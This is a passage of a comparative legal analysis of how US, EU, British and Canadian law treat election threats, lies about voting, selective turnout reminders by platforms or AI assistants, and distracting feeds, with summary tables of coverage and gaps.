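Kramer admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had been charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a straw poll the national party hadn't approved. Juries don't give reasons, and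 the acquittal sets no precedent on AI voices.

The acquittal didn't block the civil suit, in which the plaintiffs only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each of three voters who got the call. All three had realized the call was fake and voted anyway, but section 11(b) covers attempts, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that a message lowered turnout. Showing that would be close to impossible for a few thousand calls.

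The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, called the judgment a "critical precedent". It's fairly weak as precedent, because Kramer never appeared in court and the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The report also assumed, without deciding, that private groups can sue under section 11(b). Courts disagree about this, and a federal appeals court suggested in 2025 that Congress meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. The Justice Department supported private suits earlier in the case, according to the League's summary. If courts reject private suits, enforcement of section 11(b) will depend on the administration in power.

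The fine, about $600 per call, was for faking the caller ID, not for the cloned voice or the effect on voters. The Free Speech Project notes that the FCC outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices after the primary. The FCC did so by ruling that they fall under an existing ban on using artificial voices in robocalls without the recipient's consent. Neither the caller ID rule nor this ban would apply to the same voice in an online video or an AI assistant.

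### Discouraging opinions

Telling people that voting is pointless, or that their party's candidate doesn't deserve their vote, is generally legal. However, foreign nationals may not spend money on adverts for or against American candidates, and the law can require some advertisers to identify themselves.

These disclosure rules are weaker online. An advert on television or radio that names a federal candidate in the last 60 days before a general election can trigger disclosure even if it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but the same advert on the internet usually won't trigger it. An online advert that calls for an election boycott without naming a candidate, like many of the suppression adverts of 2016, can fall outside the disclosure rules altogether. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, urges Congress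 to apply the television rules to digital adverts.

### Selective reminders and campaign finance

A campaign may legally limit its voting reminders to its own supporters. For a platform or an AI company, the main constraint is the federal ban on corporate contributions to candidates, and free services can count as contributions. But since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, a company may spend as much as it likes on its own election messages if it acts independently of candidates and parties.

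Federal law exempts "nonpartisan activity designed to encourage individuals to vote or to register to vote" from its definition of election spending. Regulations from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, set conditions for a company's voter drive aimed at the public:

- The company must not urge people to vote for or against a candidate or party.
- It must not coordinate the drive with a candidate or party.
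- It must not aim a turnout drive mainly at people registered with the party it favours.
- It must not withhold help or information because of someone's politics, and it must tell recipients this in writing.
- It must not pay workers according to how many of one side's supporters they register or take to the polls.

Facebook in Zittrain's story would clearly fail the fourth condition, but that only means losing the exemption. The reminders might then count as election spending, which *Citizens United* allows. Since a plain reminder doesn't support or oppose any candidate, the company probably wouldn't have to report it as an independent expenditure.

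A company that agreed with a campaign on whom to remind would face more legal risk, because the reminders could be an illegal contribution, but the outcome would still be uncertain. The FEC's rule on coordinated communications mostly excludes unpaid material online, including what a platform posts on its own site. A broader rule covers other coordinated spending, but the company's lawyers could point to a 2024 FEC opinion that allowed a Texas political committee to coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates, partly because canvassing isn't a "public communication" under the rules.

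The company's motive matters too. In 2021 the FEC dismissed complaints that Twitter had illegally helped Biden by limiting the spread of a story about his son. In 2023 it dismissed a Republican complaint about Gmail's spam filters. In both cases the FEC accepted that the company had commercial reasons for its actions. A platform that showed reminders to whoever was most likely to click could make the same argument, and its logs might not contain evidence against it.

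In early December 2026 the FEC couldn't act on such a complaint. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on 7 December that the commission had two members and needed four for a quorum. It had lacked one for 19 months, including most of the midterm campaign. More than 300 enforcement cases had piled up, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, whose confirmation would restore the quorum.

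A restored FEC would have two Democrats and two Republicans. Issue One notes that four commissioners must agree to open an investigation or penalize a violation, so every such decision would have to be unanimous. A complaint that a company had secretly helped one party seems especially likely to end in deadlock. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without the FEC, but it would still have to prove that a violation occurred.

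Charities are more restricted than companies. A charity that ran a voter drive biased towards one candidate could lose its tax exemption. A selective reminder could therefore be illegal for a charity but legal for a platform that reaches a hundred times as many people.

### Distraction and payment

No federal election law stops a platform from releasing its most absorbing videos on election day. The videos are legal, and the platform hasn't threatened or lied to anyone. A prosecutor would need more than the timing of the release.

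The conduct could be illegal if it involves payment. Federal law bans paying or offering to pay people to register or vote in a federal election, punishable by up to five years in prison. The ban applies even if the offer is open to both sides. In 2008 Starbucks advertised free coffee for people who had voted, but after questions about whether the offer was legal, it gave coffee to anyone who asked. An AI assistant that offered users a free month of service for voting would raise the same legal problem.

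Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 597, covers payments to a person "either to vote or withhold his vote". Suppose a game gave players valuable credits for staying online until the polls closed. The company would be breaking the law if it offered the credits in return for not voting. But if it rewarded people only for playing, and they could have voted earlier in the day, the offer would look like an ordinary promotion.

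### What the First Amendment allows

The law covers threats better than selective reminders in large part because of the Constitution. The First Amendment does not protect true threats. Even so, the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show the speaker consciously disregarded the risk that others would see the words as threatening. Defendants could use that decision to argue that section 11(b) also requires some proof of their state of mind when the alleged intimidation consists only of speech.

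Lies about voting procedures are probably the next easiest to ban. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The remark was in a footnote and the case was about clothing at polling places, so it isn't a full ruling. But it is consistent with the Michigan decision and is good support for laws like Virginia's.

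Courts have been skeptical of broader bans on political lies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false, and federal appeals courts later struck down Ohio and Minnesota laws against false campaign statements. Such bans require a judge or official to decide which political claims are true, often in the middle of a campaign.

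State laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) have met the same objection. More than two dozen states had passed such laws by 2025. California banned distributing some deceptive election content for up to 120 days before an election, and a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A federal judge blocked most of that law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a California law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

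A challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law failed at an early stage in January 2025 because one plaintiff lacked standing to sue and the other had waited too long. The decision didn't establish that the law is constitutional, so the California rulings are more informative about free speech, though they don't bind courts in other states. In any case, a deepfake law wouldn't apply to a truthful reminder or an ordinary video.

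Selective reminders raise the separate question of how far a platform's choice of what to show people counts as its own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that a state may not interfere to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". A reminder that the company itself writes has an even stronger claim to protection.

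The court left open whether free-speech protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". Oddly, a company that deliberately favoured one party might therefore have a stronger free-speech defence than one whose click-maximizing software did so by accident. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether decisions that a company hands over to an AI are still the company's expression.

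### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI, but none of its attempts had become a statute by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces them to an executive order from December 2025. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The Justice Department's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), followed in January.

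An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can ask a court to strike one down. In April the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law. It was the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

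Congress could override state laws directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws that apply generally and rules for people who deploy or use AI. In November Trahan proposed also letting states keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones do.

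None of this seems likely to affect Virginia's or Minnesota's bans on lying to voters, which apply whether or not the liar uses AI. Deepfake laws mostly regulate the people who distribute fakes, so they are also largely outside the FRONTIER Act. First Amendment challenges are a bigger threat to them. A new state law requiring AI developers to audit how they deliver voting information would be more likely to be affected.

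### Whether to close the gap

The best case is for a narrow new law. Congress or a state could require large platforms and AI assistants that offer basic voting information to offer it regardless of users' politics. The FEC's conditions for nonpartisan drives already include this principle, but a company can ignore it if it gives up the exemption. A separate legal duty would remove that option and still let the company endorse candidates openly.

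Supporters could compare such a law to the rule that a broadcaster who gives airtime to one candidate must generally offer the same opportunity to opponents. They could also argue that secrecy makes political competition a poor remedy, because a rival can answer an endorsement but may never learn that a platform left the rival's supporters out. The law would be easier to enforce than one that required proof of lost votes, since an investigator would only have to show unequal treatment.

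The free-speech objection is that choosing an audience is part of speaking. Unions, churches and newspapers all urge some people to vote and not others, and Zittrain himself opposed a ban for much the same reason. The comparison with broadcasters is also weak, because courts justified broadcasting rules partly by the scarcity of radio frequencies. A court might ask for evidence of a real problem, and nobody has yet proved that a company sent selective reminders for political ends.

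A company that feared a lawsuit over every accidental gap might also stop sending reminders, which would lower turnout on both sides. And a state attorney general who was running for office could be the one enforcing the law. Limiting the law to deliberate use of political data would reduce both problems, but a company would then not be liable if its software produced the same gap while optimizing for clicks.

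Requiring companies to keep records and disclose how they choose the audience for voting information would restrict speech less. This requirement could still be challenged, since a federal appeals court in 2019 blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political adverts on their websites. A duty to keep records for investigators is easier to defend than a duty to publish them, and the other rules would be hard to enforce without records.

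There is no comparable case for a law against distraction. Officials would have to decide which films, matches and videos were too distracting to allow on election day, and most of the people watching would have voted anyway or never intended to vote. Longer voting periods would reduce the harm without restricting what anyone can publish.

### Coverage by type of conduct

| Conduct | Main US law | Required proof | Gap |
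| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | Section 11(b), the Klan Act, the 1957 act and federal crimes | Intimidation or an attempt under section 11(b); an agreement under the Klan Act; knowledge or purpose for the crimes | Courts disagree on whether private groups can sue under section 11(b) |
| False information about how to vote | Section 241, some state laws, and phone rules for robocalls | An agreement between people under section 241; usually knowledge and intent under state law | People acting alone in states without such a law, and chatbot errors |
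| Discouraging opinion | Limits on foreign spending and disclosure rules for some adverts | Who paid, and usually that the message concerned a candidate | Most opinions, and many online adverts that name no candidate |
| Selective truthful reminders | Ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates | Coordination with a candidate or party, and a purpose of influencing the election | A company that acts independently |
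| Pure distraction | None, unless the sender pays people not to vote | A payment or offer in return for not voting | Entertainment without such a payment, however well timed |

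## Checking the conduct against European, British and Canadian law

European Union (EU) law goes furthest on true reminders sent only to one side's supporters, where American law is weakest, mostly by limiting the use of data about people's politics. The EU largely leaves threats and lies about how to vote to each country's criminal law. In Germany, tricking someone into not voting, or trying to, carries up to two years in prison. France punishes people who use false news to make voters abstain, but prosecutors must show that at least one voter did abstain.

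### What counts as a political advert

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It defines a message as political advertising if it comes from a party, candidate or other political actor, or if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election result or people's voting behaviour. Most of these messages are paid for, but the definition also includes messages that an organization produces and spreads itself.

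Voting behaviour almost certainly includes turnout. The regulation exempts official messages that promote participation, and the exemption would be unnecessary if such messages fell outside the definition. It covers a reminder from an election authority but may not cover one from Facebook.

Anyone who publishes a paid political advert must label it, name the sponsor, and disclose what it cost and how it was targeted, including any use of AI. In the three months before an election, advert sellers must refuse most sponsors from outside the EU. These EU rules would cover a paid call to boycott an election even if it named no candidate. American disclosure rules often don't cover such calls online. The EU rules don't require the advert to be true, and they don't apply to personal opinions.

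The records could also help an investigation. In the last month before an election, larger companies must answer a regulator's request within 48 hours. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot of a public EU-wide advert library opened on 12 October 2026.

### The limits on targeting

A sender may use personal data to choose who sees an online political advert only under three conditions:

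- The sender collected the data from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising.
- The sender doesn't profile people using sensitive data, which includes their political opinions.

An American campaign that buys a voter file with support scores would fail the first and third conditions. Guessing people's politics from the pages they visit also counts as using their political opinions, even if the guess is wrong. Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers, but they lose this exception if they use personal data to pick which members get a message. An analyst forecasting a lawful online campaign in Europe should therefore assume a lower q than in the United States, and little or no gain from choosing the most responsive people. It is less clear whether "online" advertising includes ordinary text messages.

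The regulation's definition of targeting includes leaving people out, which is what Zuckerberg does in Zittrain's story. The labelling rules wouldn't cover a platform's own reminder, because nobody sold an advertising service, but the limits on targeting would. A regulator would have to prove that the platform designed the reminder to influence voting and used personal data to decide who saw it. An instruction to skip one party's supporters would be good evidence of both. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone's vote was lost. The fine could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

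The case against the platform is weaker if software that maximizes clicks happens to show the reminder mostly to one side's supporters. The platform would still be using personal data, probably without the required consent. But it could argue that a neutral reminder isn't political advertising, and a regulator can't infer what a message was designed to do solely from its effect.

### The platforms' withdrawal

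Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply, though politicians can still post without paying. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" and objected to the limits on targeting. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Google complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad and that there was no reliable data on local elections across 27 countries.

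Political adverts have continued to appear. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes a study of Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026. Researchers found at least 2,457 political adverts on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned them worldwide since 2019. Meta removed less than 1% of the adverts while they were running. After the researchers met the company, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours, which suggests Meta could have found many of the adverts sooner.

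In Hungary, one group ran 94 adverts for AI-generated videos before the April 2026 election. According to EDMO's *The Houdini Ads*, Meta labelled 89 of them as political, but only after the group had spent about €148,000. The most popular video had 28 million views, while comparable videos without adverts had at most 57,000. Some of that gap may exist because sponsors promote the videos they expect to do well.

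The withdrawal makes monitoring harder, because an advert that nobody declares as political carries no sponsor's name or targeting details. Google also deleted seven years of records on political adverts in the EU, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025).

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the platforms would probably have kept running political adverts if the law had covered only transparency. Canada's experience partly supports this. A 2018 Canadian law required large platforms to keep a public registry of political adverts but did not impose European-style limits on targeting. Facebook complied, but Google refused political adverts in the 2019 election. Dropping the EU's targeting limits would remove the part of the regulation that best fits a selective reminder to vote,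 which a platform can send whether or not it sells adverts.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risk of "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in *Systemic Risk in Digital Services*, 2024). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

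The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) explain what this means for elections and recommend, among other things, that platforms help users find official information about how to vote. A platform that gave this help only to one party's supporters would struggle to show that it had managed the risk properly. The Commission could act against it without proving that the election result had changed.

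The main enforcement example shows how slow the process can be. Romanians voted in the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024, amid claims of manipulation on TikTok. The Commission asked TikTok for information five days after the vote and opened formal proceedings on 17 December, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The Commission is examining whether TikTok guarded against manipulation of its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, and how the company handled paid political content.

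Romania's constitutional court had already annulled the vote on 6 December under national law. The Commission's case was still open in 2026, as were similar ones against X and Meta, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok announced changes, including a team of 120 experts for Romanian elections, so an open case can change a company's behaviour before a ruling.

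The act also gives researchers a right to request platform data that is already public. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study risks such as those to elections. They could ask how many people in different groups saw a voting reminder, which would be enough to reveal unequal treatment.

Getting the data can still be difficult. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for a faulty advert library and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Carolan reports that the researchers who studied Cyprus's election five months later still couldn't get the data they needed from X.

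These rules apply to an AI assistant only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU by autumn 2025, far above the threshold for designation, so an investigator should check the current list of designated services.

### The AI Act

Two parts of the EU's AI Act could apply to turnout. The first, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator has to prove that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent to change behaviour if the system had that effect.

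A chatbot that deliberately gave one side's supporters the wrong election date would come closest to breaking the ban, but it's uncertain whether a lost vote counts as "significant harm". The act's introduction mentions health and financial interests in particular, though it doesn't limit harm to those.

The second part classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote. Such systems remain legal, but their developers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools that organize a campaign's logistics, are exempt.

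This exception could cover the more effective tool. A bot that texts with voters to get them to the polls would probably be high-risk. Software that ranks supporters by how likely they are to respond to a text might be exempt, because voters see the text but not the ranking. A campaign probably gains far more voters from the texts themselves than from conversations with a bot, so software that chooses who receives the texts could affect more votes.

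The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in late July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The ban on manipulation was not postponed. France, Spain, Italy and Poland are due to hold elections in 2027, probably before the high-risk duties begin.

### A feed that distracts without an advert

Suppose a platform's feed or an assistant's suggestions became unusually absorbing on election day for people likely to support one party, while the company sold no adverts and showed nothing false. Which rule would most likely apply depends on how the system chose those people.

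| Rule | What a regulator would have to prove | Likely to apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law | The system used people's political opinions, or data revealing them, without explicit consent or another legal exception | Yes, if politics determined who was distracted |
| Digital Services Act | The service is a designated one, the risk to the election was foreseeable, and the company failed to assess or reduce it | Possibly |
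| AI Act's ban on manipulation | A manipulative technique impaired people's decisions and made significant harm likely | Probably not |
| AI Act's high-risk rules, from December 2027 | The developer intended the system to influence voting | Only with evidence of that purpose |
| Political advertising regulation | The company spread a message designed to influence voting | Probably not, since the content is entertainment |

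The GDPR fits deliberate distraction best because it restricts the use of political data whatever the purpose. A single rule that selects an audience by party could be enough to make the case, and the regulator wouldn't have to measure turnout. The case would be much harder to make if the system only maximized viewing time and happened to keep one side's supporters watching longer.

The Digital Services Act could still apply to that accidental version. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design* said TikTok should consider changes such as disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective screen-time breaks. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the Commission announced a second preliminary finding on 6 November 2026, about a "rabbit hole" effect in TikTok's main feed. Neither finding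 is final. They show that the Commission is willing to challenge a feed's design even when no advert is involved, but applying that approach to turnout would be new.

The weak evidence on distraction would be a problem for the Commission. The estimate of the effect is small and rests largely on assumptions, so a company could reasonably say that it could not have foreseen the effect. That defence would fail if the company's own experiments had shown a fall in turnout, so the Commission should first ask for the results of any experiments it ran.

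The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI fits this conduct poorly, since an entertaining video isn't manipulative merely because someone watches it instead of voting. If internal messages proved that the company wanted to keep people from voting, the feed would become a high-risk system under the Act, which brings safety duties but not an automatic ban.

### Britain

British law covers threats and lies about voting in a single offence, called undue influence. Since the Elections Act 2022, the offence has included any act designed to deceive someone about how an election is run. One person acting alone can commit it, so a case like Douglass Mackey's wouldn't depend on proving an agreement. Prosecutors must prove purpose, which would usually exclude a chatbot's mistake. Judges can void an election if such offences were widespread enough that they could reasonably have affected the result.

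The same act requires digital imprints, which are statements of who is behind political material online. Paid adverts need one all year round if their main purpose is to win or reduce support for a party, candidate or elected politician. An anonymous advert that says voting is pointless but mentions none of these would probably fall outside the rule, as would a platform's neutral reminder to vote.

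Britain also limits what companies and other outside groups can spend on campaigning, unlike the United States after *Citizens United*. A selective reminder counts as campaigning if it can reasonably be seen as intended to help a party. Choosing the recipients by their political opinions could separately break British data protection law, which is close to the GDPR but lets registered parties use such data for campaigning.

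The Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, is mainly about voter registration, political donations and lowering the voting age to 16. Those provisions wouldn't stop a platform from reminding only one side's supporters to vote. Anyone assessing a British case would need to check whether the bill has passed and in what form.

### Canada

Canada responded to the 2011 robocalls with a 2014 law that requires companies that make election calls, and the parties and groups that hire them, to register with the telecommunications regulator within 48 hours of the first call. They must also keep the scripts of live calls and copies of recorded messages. The rules on automated calls cover synthesized voices, so they should also apply to cloned voices.

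The registry is more useful for investigating a false call than for stopping it, because the regulator publishes the registrations only after the election. It covers phone calls but not texts or chatbots, and someone planning a crime may not register. But it makes an unregistered call suspicious in itself. The same model could work for AI systems if companies had to register election bots and keep records of the bots' instructions.

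Canadian law also makes it a crime to try to prevent someone from voting. In 2014 a court sentenced Michael Sona, a former Conservative campaign worker, to nine months in jail for his part in misleading calls to about 6,700 phone numbers in Guelph, Ontario. The prosecution didn't have to prove how many people stayed home. Like Britain, Canada limits outside groups' spending on partisan campaigning, but it has no election rule against distracting people.

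### Comparison with the United States

| Conduct | EU | Britain | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | National criminal law | Undue influence | Criminal offence |
| False information about how to vote | National criminal law, plus platforms' duty to manage risks | Undue influence, if designed to deceive | Criminal offence, plus records of calls |
| Discouraging opinion | Legal, but paid adverts need labels and most foreign sponsors are barred for three months | Legal, with an imprint if aimed at a party or politician | Legal, with disclosure and foreign-spending rules for some adverts |
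| Selective truthful reminders | Limits on targeting and the GDPR | Data protection law, and spending limits if partisan | Spending limits if partisan |
| Pure distraction | The GDPR if the sender used political data, and possibly the Digital Services Act | Data protection law if the sender used political data | No specific election rule |

The biggest difference from the United States is that an EU regulator can act against a company that secretly reminds only one side's supporters to vote, even if the company never spoke to a candidate. The EU can also require a large platform to address a risk to elections before anyone proves harm. Britain and Canada have nationwide offences that cover a person acting alone who lies about voting, whereas American law depends on the state.

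American law is stronger in some respects. Unlike the British offence, section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act covers threats without requiring proof of purpose. Voters themselves have used it to get a court order quickly.

American researchers can also find out who voted much more easily. Outside a few countries such as Denmark and Sweden, European researchers can't get anything like an American voter file. They may therefore be able to learn who saw a reminder but not whether those people voted, while American researchers can usually learn who voted but not who saw a reminder.
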